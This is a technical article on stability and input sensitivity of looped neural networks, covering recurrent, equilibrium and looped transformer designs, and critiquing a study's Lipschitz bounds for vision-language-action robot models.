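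A change of units gives a much better bound than either shortcut. If the second coordinate is multiplied by 50, the 5 in $M$ becomes 0.1 and the spectral norm falls to 0.951. Converting into the new units and back costs a factor of at most 50, so

$$\|M^K\| \le 50 \times 0.951^K$$

For $K = 12$ repetitions, this bound is 27.5, while the true value is 18.8. The bound tends to zero as $K$ grows. The same rescaling tightens the bound between two separate stages. In a loop, the conversion factor enters the bound only once, because the conversions between repetitions cancel. Every matrix with spectral radius below 1 has a norm below 1 after some linear change of coordinates, though the conversion factor may be very large.

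### Loops that read the input again

Many loops receive the original input at every step, so that $h_k = \phi(h_{k-1}, x)$. Such a loop needs two constants: $L_h$ for changes to the state and $L_x$ for changes to the input. If the input changes by $\delta$ and both runs start from the same state, the deviation $e_k$ after step $k$ satisfies

$$e_k \le L_h e_{k-1} + L_x\delta$$

This is the recursion for stages with errors of their own, with the repeated input change in place of the stage error. Adding up the contributions gives, for $L_h \neq 1$,

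$$e_K \le L_x\,\frac{1 - L_h^K}{1 - L_h}\,\delta$$

and $e_K \le KL_x\delta$ for $L_h = 1$. With $L_x = 1$, the multipliers of $\delta$ are:

| Loop | $K = 4$ | $K = 8$ | $K = 12$ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input at every step, $L_h = 0.8$ | 2.95 | 4.16 | 4.66 | 5 |
| Input at every step, $L_h = 1$ | 4 | 8 | 12 | None |
| Input at every step, $L_h = 1.1$ | 4.64 | 11.4 | 21.4 | None |
| Input as starting state only, $L_h = 0.8$ | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0 |

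When $L_h$ is below 1, the bound approaches a limit at which each step removes as much accumulated deviation as it adds. Using $L_h^K$ for a loop that rereads its input would give 0.07 instead of 4.66 at $K = 12$, too low by a factor of 68. If the starting states also differ, the bound gains the term $L_h^K e_0$.

The last row also shows why a small constant may be undesirable. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses loops that read the input only at the start. If the spectral radius of the Jacobian at a fixed point is below 1, the loop reaches that point easily, but the influence of the starting state decays exponentially with depth, so the result hardly depends on the input. If the spectral radius is above 1, the loop practically never reaches the fixed point.

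The same decay limits the memory of a recurrent network, which reads a new input at each step. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, calculate how many recent inputs are enough to reproduce the state within a distance $\varepsilon$. If no input is longer than $B$ and the network starts from zero, the number is

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\big(L_xB/((1-L_h)\varepsilon)\big)}{\ln(1/L_h)}$$

For $L_h = 0.8$, $L_x = B = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last 28 inputs suffice, however long the sequence is.

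### Sensitivity of a fixed point

If a loop runs until its state stops changing, the result is a fixed point $z^*$, which satisfies $z^* = \phi(z^*, x)$. Some networks, called equilibrium networks, solve this equation directly instead of running a set number of steps. Let $J$ and $B$ be the Jacobians of $\phi$ with respect to the state and the input at the fixed point. A small input change $dx$ moves the fixed point by $dz$, and both sides of the equation must change equally:

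$$dz = J\,dz + B\,dx, \qquad \text{so} \qquad dz = (I - J)^{-1}B\,dx$$

provided that $I - J$ is invertible. If the spectral radius of $J$ is below 1,

$$(I - J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + \cdots$$

where each term is the effect of reading the changed input one step earlier. If the norm of $J$ is at most $L_h < 1$, the series sums to at most $1/(1 - L_h)$ in norm. This reproduces the limit of 5 for $L_h = 0.8$.

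The eigenvalues are again a poor guide for non-normal matrices. With $J = M$ and $B = I$,

$$(I - M)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 500 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the fixed point can move 500 times as far as the input. The estimate from the spectral radius, $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$, is 50 times too low. If the loop stops after 12 steps, its sensitivity is 171, about a third of the final value.

A fixed point can also be insensitive to the input even if repeatedly applying the stage never reaches it. The equation $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2z + x)$ has the solution $z = x/3$ for positive $x$, and the formula correctly gives a sensitivity of $1/(1 + 2) = 1/3$. For $x = 3$ the fixed point is 1, but iteration from 0 alternates between 0 and 3 forever.

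### Jacobians along the path

In a nonlinear loop, the Jacobian changes with the state. The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians at the states the loop actually visits. If $J_k$ and $B_k$ are the Jacobians of step $k$ with respect to the state and the input, the sensitivity after $K$ steps is

$$\frac{dh_K}{dx} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} J_K J_{K-1} \cdots J_{k+1} B_k$$

The Jacobian at the fixed point determines this sum only if the loop spends nearly all its steps close to the fixed point. Knowing the spectral radius at every state does not help either. Suppose the Jacobian alternates between

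$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, yet a change in the second coordinate doubles at every step and is 4,096 times as large after 12 steps. Norms can bound this growth. If the Jacobian's norm is at most $L_h$ on a convex region that contains all the states, a change grows by a factor of at most $L_h^K$ over $K$ steps.

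Buehlmaier found this difference between the fixed point and the path in a looped transformer of width 32, trained to copy a symbol across a gap of up to six tokens in eight iterations. Each token could attend only to itself and the token before it, so the symbol had to travel one position at a time. On two test inputs, the spectral radius of the Jacobian was 0.72 and 0.73 at the fixed point. At the state after eight iterations it was 1.24 and 1.66, with norms of 2.98 and 2.62. Accuracy on the largest gap was 100% after eight iterations, 42% after ten, and no better than chance from twelve onwards. The Jacobian at the fixed point therefore describes a state in which the model no longer gives the right answer.

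### The constant of a whole block

For the simplest recurrent network, $h_k = \tanh(Wh_{k-1} + Ux)$, the norm of $W$ is a valid choice for $L_h$. A transformer block contains attention, normalisation, feed-forward layers and residual connections, so no single weight matrix determines its constant. For example, if a linear layer with norm 0.9 is inside a residual connection, the sum rule gives a bound of 1.9 for one repetition and about 2,200 for 12, whereas using the matrix norm alone would give 0.28 for 12. If a normalisation layer with a constant of 2 precedes the linear layer, the bounds rise to 2.8 for one repetition and about 232,000 for 12.

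With attention, the Lipschitz constant also depends on the state. Yudin and colleagues give a bound of this kind, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also presents. The same block can therefore have a different local constant at each repetition, so a bound for the loop must cover every state the loop can reach, including intermediate ones.

Sharing weights also changes how an error in a weight affects the output. If $h_K = w^Kh_0$, a small change in $w$ moves the output $K$ times as far as the same change to one of $K$ separate weights. With matrices, the effects of the repetitions may partly cancel. *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for training updates, where a shared weight receives gradients from $R$ repetitions and is then used in all of them. Its bound on the resulting output change is larger than the bound for separate weights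 by a factor that remains moderate if the repetitions are nearly unrelated and can reach the order of $R$ if they are aligned. The method therefore uses stronger skip connections and smaller initial weights than is usual at the same depth. In language models the size of GPT-2 Small and Medium, this lowered the validation loss at every loop count above one.

### Limiting the carry in looped transformers

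Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write a looped transformer as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)$$

Here $e$ is the encoded input, $A$, which Buehlmaier calls the carry, determines how much of the previous state the loop keeps, and $R$ contains the nonlinear effect of the transformer block. Prairie and colleagues drop $R$ and study the remaining linear loop to explain why such models often fail during training. This linear loop converges if the spectral radius of $A$ is below 1. Some earlier designs fix the spectral radius at 1, and others leave it unconstrained.

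In Parcae, $A$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\exp(-\Delta e^{a})$, where $a$ can be any number and $\Delta$ is positive, so every entry lies between 0 and 1 throughout training. The paper uses "spectral norm" and "spectral radius" interchangeably. The two are equal for a diagonal matrix, so this does not affect Parcae's constraint, but they can differ for the unconstrained matrices of the earlier designs.

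The constraint made training much more reliable. Of five learning rates tested, an unconstrained looped model trained successfully only at the lowest, a version with extra normalisation trained successfully at the lowest two, and Parcae trained successfully at all five. The failed runs had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more. In a separate test with a 140-million-parameter transformer converted into a loop, training diverged until Prairie and colleagues constrained the carry.

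A carry below 1 does not make the whole loop a contraction. The loop

$$h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + 10\sin h_t$$

has a carry of 0.5, and its state can never leave the range from −20 to 20 once inside it. Near zero, however, a small change grows by a factor of 10.5 per step. Buehlmaier proves the general version of the first statement. If normalisation keeps the length of the block's output below $b$ and the largest carry is $c < 1$, the state's length eventually stays below any number greater than $b/(1-c)$, and the loop has at least one fixed point. The theorem guarantees neither that the fixed point is unique nor that the loop reaches it, and it does not limit the sensitivity.

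*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) uses scaled residual connections. With $L$ layers of two sublayers each, one pass multiplies the old state by $\alpha_2\alpha_1^{2L}$ and adds scaled block outputs and the input. If $\alpha_1 = 0.95$, $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and $L = 4$, each pass keeps about 60% of the old state. This limits the size of the state as long as the block outputs are bounded, but a change in the state can still grow if the blocks amplify it more than the scaling shrinks it.

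*RD-ViT* (2026), which describes a looped vision transformer for labelling image regions, calls a spectral radius of $A$ below 1 a sufficient condition for contraction. It also gives the condition actually needed, $\rho(A) + L < 1$, where $L$ is the block's Lipschitz constant. The measured spectral radius was about 0.36, so $L$ would have to be below 0.64. Limiting the size of the block's output does not limit $L$, as the sine function above shows, yet the paper infers convergence from the bounded output. If the block also copies its input through a residual connection, the copy adds 1 to the carry, raising 0.36 to 1.36. Buehlmaier avoids this by subtracting the block's input from its output before adding the carry.

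### Measurements on small looped transformers

Buehlmaier measured the norm and spectral radius of the whole loop's Jacobian in a small variant of Parcae with 16 tokens of width 32. He initialised the weights at random ten times, ran each loop until it settled, and computed the Jacobian at the fixed point. With a carry of 0.3, the mean norm was 1.88 and the mean spectral radius 0.84. With a carry of 0.9, they were 1.07 and 0.97. Small changes eventually die out at each of these fixed points, although a single step can enlarge them.

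For a Jacobian with the mean values at carry 0.3, the norm of the twelfth power could lie between 0.12 and about 1,950. At carry 0.9, the range is 0.69 to 2.25. The range narrows because a higher carry lets the state grow larger, and layer normalisation divides by the size of the state's variation. The block's own Jacobian then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1 - c$, which leaves a matrix close to $c$ times the identity. Adding the two parts gives a one-step bound of about $c + 2.5(1 - c)$, or 2.05 at carry 0.3 and 1.15 at carry 0.9. This bound approaches 1 as the carry rises but never falls below it, so it cannot prove contraction at any carry Buehlmaier tested.

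One of the ten loops with carry 0.3 and two of the ten with carry 0.9 had not settled after 20,000 iterations, although their carry was below 1. They were still moving within a bounded region and had no settled state at which to compute a Jacobian, so the means above cover only the loops that settled.

A high carry also makes a loop slow to settle. Layer normalisation removes any constant added to every entry of a token, so such a change does not affect the block's output and fades at a rate set by the carry alone. If every channel has the same carry $c$, then $c$ is therefore an eigenvalue of the loop's Jacobian, and the spectral radius is at least $c$. A single channel with a high carry can also slow the whole loop. With a carry of 0.5 in all 32 channels, one loop settled in 168 iterations. Raising the carry of one channel to 0.99 increased this to 1,535.

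The eigenvalues also don't reflect any influence between tokens if each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The Jacobian then has only zeros above its block diagonal, so the blocks below the diagonal affect its norm but not its eigenvalues, like the 5 in $M$. In Buehlmaier's loops, however, most of the difference between norm and spectral radius came from within the tokens.

He also observed large transient growth directly when he scaled down the input to the normalisation layers. Some small perturbations grew 147-fold over the next eight iterations, but every loop he tested returned to its original fixed point.

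These measurements say little about large trained models. Random weights show what the architecture tends to do before training, and training can change it. The copying model had a lower spectral radius at its fixed point after training than before, about 0.72 instead of 0.84, but this evidence comes from two inputs to one model. Width matters too. With a carry of 0.9 and 100 initialisations at each width, Buehlmaier found:

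| Width | Mean distance of the spectral radius from 1 | Mean norm | Runs that never settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.021 | 1.07 | 17 |
| 64 | 0.015 | 1.07 | 20 |
| 128 | 0.009 | 1.08 | 19 |
| 256 | 0.006 | 1.08 | 29 |

The spectral radius is closer to 1 at larger widths, but these four rows are too few to show whether the trend continues. The largest Parcae model has 1.3 billion parameters and uses RMS normalisation, while Buehlmaier's variant uses layer normalisation and has no separate input term. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) also finds that normalisation limits the Jacobian's spectrum in repeated self-attention, and that its theoretical upper bound is loose compared with the measured values. It leaves out masking, position information and feed-forward layers, so it too differs from the looped transformers in use.

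### Recurrent networks that contract at every step

Miller and Hardt call a recurrent model stable if a single $\lambda < 1$ can be used as $L_h$ for every input and every pair of states. The tanh network is stable if the norm of $W$ is below 1. To keep it there, after each training step they lower any singular value that is too large.

The LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, needs stricter conditions. For a forget gate that never exceeds $f < 1$, Miller and Hardt limit the maximum-norm constants of two state matrices to $1 - f$, a third to $(1-f)^2$ and the last to $(1-f)/4$. With $f = 0.5$, these limits are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each step then contracts in the maximum norm, but contraction in the Euclidean norm is guaranteed only over several steps. For a state with 256 entries, converting between the norms can introduce a factor of up to 16, so contracting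 by a factor of 0.8 per step in the maximum norm guarantees a Euclidean contraction only after 13 steps.

Simple recurrent networks performed about equally well with and without the stability constraint on the four tasks tested. LSTMs did too when predicting music or labelling the words of travel queries, but the constraint made them worse at modelling language. Their word-level perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 95.7 to 113.2, and their character-level error rose from 1.4 to 1.9 bits per character.

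The unconstrained language models may nevertheless have been stable in practice. Miller and Hardt fed them inputs from the data and searched for the pairs of states that moved apart most. The character model contracted over about 80 steps and the word model over about 100. These results don't guarantee contraction on other inputs, and a model that contracts over 80 steps can still expand changes over the first few. But on short pieces of music, models that expanded changes by a factor of up to about 3.5 per step predicted better than more stable ones.

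Revay and Manchester (*Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2019) argue that stability constraints on recurrent networks usually limit expressiveness too much. They define each state as the solution of an equation instead of by a direct formula, which gives them a more flexible set of stable models. In their tests, controlling stability this way made training faster and improved performance.

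### Equilibrium networks with guarantees

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, study the fixed point of $z = \sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$, where the activation $\sigma$ has slopes between 0 and 1. They require that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big((I - W) + (I - W)^\top\big) \succeq mI, \qquad m > 0$$

meaning that the matrix on the left has no eigenvalue below $m$. Writing $W = (1-m)I - P^\top P + Q - Q^\top$ ensures this for any square matrices $P$ and $Q$, so ordinary training can adjust both freely. Every $W$ with norm $\lambda < 1$ meets the condition with $m = 1 - \lambda$, but so do many matrices with much larger norms.

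The condition guarantees exactly one fixed point for every input, but not that plain repetition finds it. The earlier equation $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2z + x)$ satisfies the condition with $W = -2$ and $m = 3$, yet repetition alternates between 0 and 3 for $x = 3$. Winston and Kolter therefore use methods that provably converge. The simplest one mixes the old state into each update. With a weight of 0.25 on the new value, the example gives 0, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.98, and converges to 1.

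The number $m$ also bounds the sensitivity. Let $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$ be the differences between two inputs and their fixed points. The slope condition that LipSDP uses says that $\Delta z^\top(\Delta v - \Delta z) \ge 0$, where $\Delta v = W\Delta z + U\Delta x$ is the difference between the activations' inputs. Rearranging gives

$$m\|\Delta z\|^2 \le \Delta z^\top(I - W)\Delta z \le \Delta z^\top U\Delta x \le \|U\|\,\|\Delta x\|\,\|\Delta z\|$$

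so $\|\Delta z\| \le (\|U\|/m)\,\|\Delta x\|$. For $W = -2$ and $U = 1$, the bound is 1/3, which is exact. Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, in *Estimating Lipschitz constants of monotone deep equilibrium models*, emphasise that such a bound does not depend on depth, even though the network corresponds to infinitely many layers. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) obtains consistently tighter bounds from semidefinite programs, especially in the maximum norm.

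The monotone condition excludes some harmless networks. For $W = M$, the symmetric part of $I - M$ has an eigenvalue of −2.4, so the condition fails, although the fixed point exists and is unique. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, solve this by giving each unit its own multiplier, as LipSDP does. If the output is $W_oz$ plus a constant, and a positive diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ satisfies

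$$2\Lambda - \Lambda W - W^\top\Lambda - \frac{1}{\gamma}\big(W_o^\top W_o + \Lambda UU^\top\Lambda\big) \succ 0$$

then the fixed point is unique and $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound from input to output. With $W = M$ and $U = W_o = I$, the multipliers 0.02 and 50 give a bound of 500.5. When both units are active, the sensitivity is 500.2, so the bound is almost exact.

Revay and colleagues parameterize the weights so that they always satisfy the inequality, and training therefore needs no extra constraint. Each epoch took about as long as for an unconstrained equilibrium network. They used adversarial attacks to measure the sensitivity of classifiers trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

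| Network | Certified bound | Observed sensitivity | Tightness ratio | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 2.91 | 1.7 | 1.8% |
| MNIST | 1 | 0.865 | 1.16 | 2.4% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.372 | 1.08 | 4.4% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.184 | 1.09 | 7.4% |
| MNIST, unconstrained | None | 239 | | 2.1% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 22.8% |

The first network was at least as accurate as the unconstrained one, whose observed sensitivity was 82 times higher. The bound is looser on SVHN, perhaps because Revay and colleagues used a more restricted set of multipliers there. Under attacks of size 5, the error was 19% with a bound of 1, compared with 49% for the unconstrained network. At size 10, only the smaller bounds reduced the error, which was 78% for the unconstrained network, 86% with a bound of 1, 65% with 0.4 and 43% with 0.2.

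Havens, Araujo and colleagues show that the special cases of this design include monotone equilibrium networks and many layers without loops, such as convex potential layers, SLL, AOL and Sandwich layers.

A loop that is guaranteed to converge may still be sensitive to its input. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) limits the Lipschitz constant with respect to the hidden state, $L_h$, but not the constant with respect to the input, $L_x$. Limiting $L_h$ can make the loop converge, but its sensitivity to the input also depends on $L_x$. If $L_h = 0.8$ and $L_x = 50$, the loop converges quickly, but the bound on its sensitivity is $L_x/(1 - L_h) = 250$.

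| Design | Condition | Fixed point | Plain repetition converges | Sensitivity to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting loop | $L_h < 1$ | Exactly one | Yes | At most $L_x/(1 - L_h)$ |
| Monotone equilibrium network | Symmetric part of $I - W$ at least $m > 0$ | Exactly one | Not always | At most $\lVert U\rVert/m$, before the output layer |
| Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network | Matrix inequality with multipliers | Exactly one | Not always | At most $\gamma$ |
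| Parcae's carry constraint | Carry between 0 and 1 | At least one, if the block's output is bounded | Not always | No bound |

These guarantees hold for the exact weights, and storing the weights in fewer bits can break them. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) proves that a monotone network keeps its unique fixed point if the norm of the weight change, $\|\Delta W\|$, is smaller than $m$. The fixed point then moves by at most a fraction $\|\Delta W\|/(m - \|\Delta W\|)$ of its length. In the paper's MNIST network, $m$ was 0.227 and rounding the weights to 8 bits gave $\|\Delta W\| = 0.035$, so the bound allows a shift of up to 18%. Across 2,560 test images and several precisions, the measured shifts were 3 to 10 times smaller than a bound of this type.

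The solver no longer converged when the weights were rounded to 3 or 4 bits. At 5 bits, rounding changed the weights by 1.25 times $m$, but the solver still converged because the margin remained positive, at 0.045. The smaller margin increased the number of iterations from 424 to about 1,730. Training with rounded weights from the start restored convergence at 4 bits, with a margin of only 0.006 and an accuracy of 96.8%.

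An equilibrium stage also adds its own error, because the solver stops before it reaches the exact fixed point. In a monotone network with margin $m$, if the fixed-point equation has a residual of norm $r$, the result is within $r/m$ of the exact solution. For $r = 0.001$, the stage error $\varepsilon_k$ is at most 0.0044 when $m = 0.227$ and at most 0.17 when $m = 0.006$.

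## A worked case: a three-stage robot control model

Trinh and colleagues apply the product rule to the pipeline $a = f_a(f_r(f_v(o), \ell))$ and compare it with measurements on three working robot models. For one model they report a bound of about 856 and a measured amplification of 0.56. The bound covers only the last stage, while the measurement covers the whole pipeline, so their ratio does not show how tight the bound is. They also test whether a reasoning loop amplifies errors at every step, but that test has a separate problem.

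### The models and the perturbations

OpenVLA-OFT, DeepThinkVLA and RD-VLA are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. OpenVLA-OFT has no separate reasoning stage, DeepThinkVLA first writes a short plan in text, and RD-VLA passes a set of internal vectors through the same transformer block 12 times. The tasks come from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles household objects. For most conditions, Trinh and colleagues ran each of 40 tasks five times with each of three random seeds, for 600 episodes per condition.

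| Model | Parameters | Output head | Success, clean | Success, image noise | Success, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | Small residual network | 96.5% | 89.0% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 3 billion | Choice among 2,048 bins per value | 93.0% | 92.7% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA | 0.5 billion | One linear layer | 89.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$ per pixel value. The attack takes ten gradient steps to find a harmful change of at most 8/255 per pixel value.

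The study's firmest result is the collapse of RD-VLA under noise. Its success rate falls from 87.5% at $\sigma = 0.01$ to 73.8% at 0.05 and 54.2% at 0.1. On LIBERO-Plus, a separate benchmark with more natural variations, RD-VLA succeeded in 15.0% of episodes with sensor noise, compared with 78.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and 88.8% for DeepThinkVLA.

The text plan seems to matter little for robustness. Replacing the object named in DeepThinkVLA's plan with a random one lowered the success rate only from 93.0% to 87.0%. With an empty plan, the success rate under image noise was 91.2% instead of 92.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment.

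The cause of RD-VLA's fragility is harder to identify. It has the loop, but it is also the smallest model, and the three models were trained differently. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes a training recipe for OpenVLA-OFT that includes random crops and random changes of brightness and colour. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes with only one model per kind of reasoning, so their success rates cannot be used to rank the kinds of reasoning themselves.

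### A bound with a missing factor

The study's bound on the end-to-end deviation is

$$\|\delta_a\|_2 \le L_{\text{action}}\; L_{\text{reasoning}}\; L_{\text{vision}}\; \|\delta_v\|_2$$

where $\delta_v$ is the change in the image and $\delta_a$ the change in the command. Trinh and colleagues give values for the first two constants but none for $L_{\text{vision}}$, so the bound has no numerical value for any of the three models.

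OpenVLA-OFT also has a seven-billion-parameter language model between its image encoder and its output head. Trinh and colleagues set $L_{\text{reasoning}}$ to 1 because OpenVLA-OFT does no explicit reasoning, so the language model has no constant unless $L_{\text{vision}}$ covers it. That constant would also have to be local because of the language model's attention layers.

### Rebuilding the action-head bound

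OpenVLA-OFT's head has an input layer, two residual blocks and an output layer. Trinh and colleagues estimated the spectral norm of each weight matrix with 100 rounds of power iteration. The two matrices in the residual blocks have norms of 8.00 and 8.15, and the sum rule adds 1 to each:

$$22.67 \times (1 + 8.00) \times (1 + 8.15) \times 0.46 \approx 856$$

The rounded factors multiply to 859, and the paper gives 855.8. Because the norms come from power iteration, the paper's figure is a close estimate of the product bound and not a certificate.

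Published descriptions of the head disagree about the size of its input. Trinh and colleagues give layer widths of 28,672, 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 and 7, while *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), a paper on compressing such models, gives an input width of 4,096 and 50.4 million parameters. Kim and colleagues count 151 million parameters, which fits the larger input:

$$28{,}672 \times 4{,}096 + 2 \times 4{,}096^2 + 4{,}096 \times 7 \approx 151 \text{ million}$$

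Since 28,672 is 7 × 4,096, the head probably takes seven hidden vectors as input, one for each number in the command. If so, a measurement of the head's sensitivity must include changes in all seven vectors.

The product contains no factor for normalisation layers. Kim and colleagues describe four layers with ReLU and mention no normalisation. The parameter count cannot confirm this, because a layer normalisation before each of the four linear layers would add only about 82,000 parameters to the 151 million. If the released code contains such layers and each has the constant $c$, the bound becomes

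$$22.67c \times (1 + 8.00c) \times (1 + 8.15c) \times 0.46c$$

This is about 12,300 for $c = 2$ and 66 for $c = 1/2$. Leaving out normalisation could therefore make the published figure too low or too high, depending on the spread of the vectors that reach each layer. Anyone who wants to use 856 as a bound for the head should check the code first.

### Why 856 and 0.56 are not comparable

The bound of 855.8 limits how much the command can change when the head's input changes, while the "empirical end-to-end Lipschitz" of 0.56 describes how much the command changes when the image changes. Trinh and colleagues contrast the two and call 855.8 a loose worst-case bound, but the ratio of the two numbers, about 1,530, does not measure how loose the bound is. A valid comparison would need the size of the change at the head's input, which the study does not report. The noise changed the command by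 0.112 on average. If it moved the head's input by a Euclidean distance of 1, the head's observed sensitivity would be 0.112 and the tightness ratio about 7,600. If it moved the input by 100, the ratio would be about 764,000.

The head bound is still almost certainly loose in these runs. At the maximum amplification of 856, a change of 0.00013 at the head's input would move the command by 0.112. Noise this strong in every pixel value very probably moves the 28,672 hidden numbers much further than that.

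The second mismatch is in the units. The figure of 0.56 is the mean command change divided by $\sigma$, the noise level of one pixel value. For a 224 × 224 colour image, multiplying $\sigma$ by 388 gives the Euclidean length of the noise, so noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ has a length of about 77.6. The table converts the study's measurements for one image of this size.

| Model and image change | Mean command change | Divided by level per pixel | Euclidean size of image change | Euclidean ratio |
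|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, noise 0.2 | 0.112 | 0.56 | 77.6 | 0.0014 |
| DeepThinkVLA, noise 0.2 | 0.368 | 1.84 | 77.6 | 0.0047 |
| RD-VLA, noise 0.2 | 0.922 | 4.61 | 77.6 | 0.012 |
| DeepThinkVLA, one-step attack, 2/255 | 0.522 | 66.6 | At most 3.0 | At least 0.17 |
| DeepThinkVLA, one-step attack, 32/255 | 1.030 | 8.2 | At most 48.7 | At least 0.021 |
| RD-VLA, ten-step attack, 4/255 | 1.510 | 96 | At most 6.1 | At least 0.25 |
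| RD-VLA, ten-step attack, 8/255 | 1.536 | 49 | At most 12.2 | At least 0.13 |

OpenVLA-OFT and RD-VLA each take two camera images as input. If Trinh and colleagues perturbed both images, the Euclidean ratios for these models are lower by a further factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Clipping the noisy pixels to the valid range would reduce the noise's Euclidean norm by at most about 30%. Both corrections are much smaller than the factor of 388 between the two scales.

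The choice of units also affects how to read a value below 1. Trinh and colleagues take 0.56 as a sign that OpenVLA-OFT's image preprocessing attenuates noise. A function that copied seven pixel values into the command would have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it would score about 2.6 on their scale because the noise in seven numbers has a typical length of $\sqrt{7}\,\sigma$. A score between 1 and 2.6 is therefore not evidence of amplification. DeepThinkVLA, at 1.84, also responds less to noise than the copying function, and only RD-VLA responds more.

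For very small noise, the published ratio would roughly estimate the Frobenius norm of the pipeline's Jacobian. With seven outputs, the spectral norm would lie between about 0.2 and 0.56 for OpenVLA-OFT and between about 1.7 and 4.6 for RD-VLA. But noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ is not small, and the ratio depends strongly on the size of the perturbation. When DeepThinkVLA was attacked with a perturbation 16 times as large, the command change only doubled, so the ratio fell by a factor of eight.

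### Two runs that see different scenes

A further problem is that Trinh and colleagues compare a clean episode with a perturbed episode step by step. At the first step, the scene is the same in both runs, apart from the perturbation. After that, the arm moves differently in each run, so the cameras record different scenes. The ratio still divides the whole difference between the commands by the added perturbation alone.

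If the clean run is lifting a can that the perturbed run failed to grasp, the commands would differ even if the noise stopped. RD-VLA failed in 85% of noisy episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 11%, so this effect probably inflates RD-VLA's figure more. It also makes the measured ratios unreliable as lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, in either set of units.

The study's data suggest that the effect is substantial. In a separate test, Trinh and colleagues added noise directly to six of the seven command values, all but the gripper. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves each command by about 0.24, and it lowered DeepThinkVLA's success rate from 93.0% to 86.7%. Image noise moved the same model's commands by more, 0.368 on average, but the success rate stayed at 92.7%. Much of that 0.368 is therefore probably a harmless difference between two successful runs. For example, if one run closes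 the gripper a few steps later than the other, the commands differ greatly at those steps even though both runs complete the task.

*Recurrent-Depth VLA* (Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced RD-VLA, says that the model's loop starts from random vectors. The commands can therefore also differ between runs on identical images, unless both runs use the same random numbers. Comparing pairs of clean runs would measure this background difference, but the study reports no such baseline.

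### The other constants

The remaining values in the bound come from several different calculations.

| Published value | How Trinh and colleagues obtained it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 855.8, OpenVLA-OFT head | Product of norms, with the sum rule | A bound for the head, if no layer is missing |
| 0.0908, RD-VLA head | Norm of the last matrix | One linear layer |
| 0.0010, DeepThinkVLA head | Width of one bin, 2/2,048 | The jump to a neighbouring bin |
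| 8.22, RD-VLA reasoning | 4.61 divided by 0.56 | A ratio between two models |
| About 1.0, DeepThinkVLA reasoning | Success hardly fell under noise | A task outcome |
| 1.192, one pass of RD-VLA's loop | Twelfth root of 8.22 | The same ratio, spread over 12 passes |

Dividing 4.61 by 0.56 isolates the effect of RD-VLA's reasoning only if the other two constants have the same product in both models. The published head constants are 0.0908 for RD-VLA and 855.8 for OpenVLA-OFT, so for the products to match, everything before RD-VLA's loop would have to be about 9,400 times as sensitive as the corresponding part of OpenVLA-OFT. This is hard to believe, since both models use image encoders that combine DINOv2 and SigLIP. The factor of 9,400 is rough because the head values are not measured sensitivities, but the study gives no reason to assume that the products are equal. If Trinh and colleagues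 had used the same method for DeepThinkVLA, its reasoning constant would be $1.84/0.56 \approx 3.3$ instead of 1.0.

Trinh and colleagues rule out RD-VLA's head as the amplifier because of the value 0.0908. The last matrix does shrink its input, but Tur and colleagues place another stack of transformer layers and an RMS normalisation between the loop and that matrix. If the vector entering the normalisation had a root mean square of 0.05, the normalisation alone could enlarge a small change by a factor of 20, which would more than cancel the shrinking. The amplification may therefore still come from the part after the loop.

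For DeepThinkVLA, the bin width is an additive jump and cannot replace a multiplier. The observed command change of 0.368 is also far larger than one bin. If spread equally over seven values, it would shift each by about 142 bins.

### The loop-depth test

If every pass through RD-VLA's loop multiplied an error by 1.192, four more passes would roughly double it ($1.192^4 \approx 2.0$). Trinh and colleagues tested this prediction by running the attack at three loop depths without retraining the model, keeping the attack limit at 8/255.

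| Passes | Success, clean | Success, attacked | Command change divided by 8/255 | Mean command change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 48.68 | 1.527 |
| 8 | 88.0% | 0.0% | 48.70 | 1.528 |
| 12 | 89.2% | 0.0% | 48.96 | 1.536 |

The ratio rose by only 0.5% between 8 and 12 passes. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the amplification comes from the encoder and the loop's fixed point and does not grow with each step.

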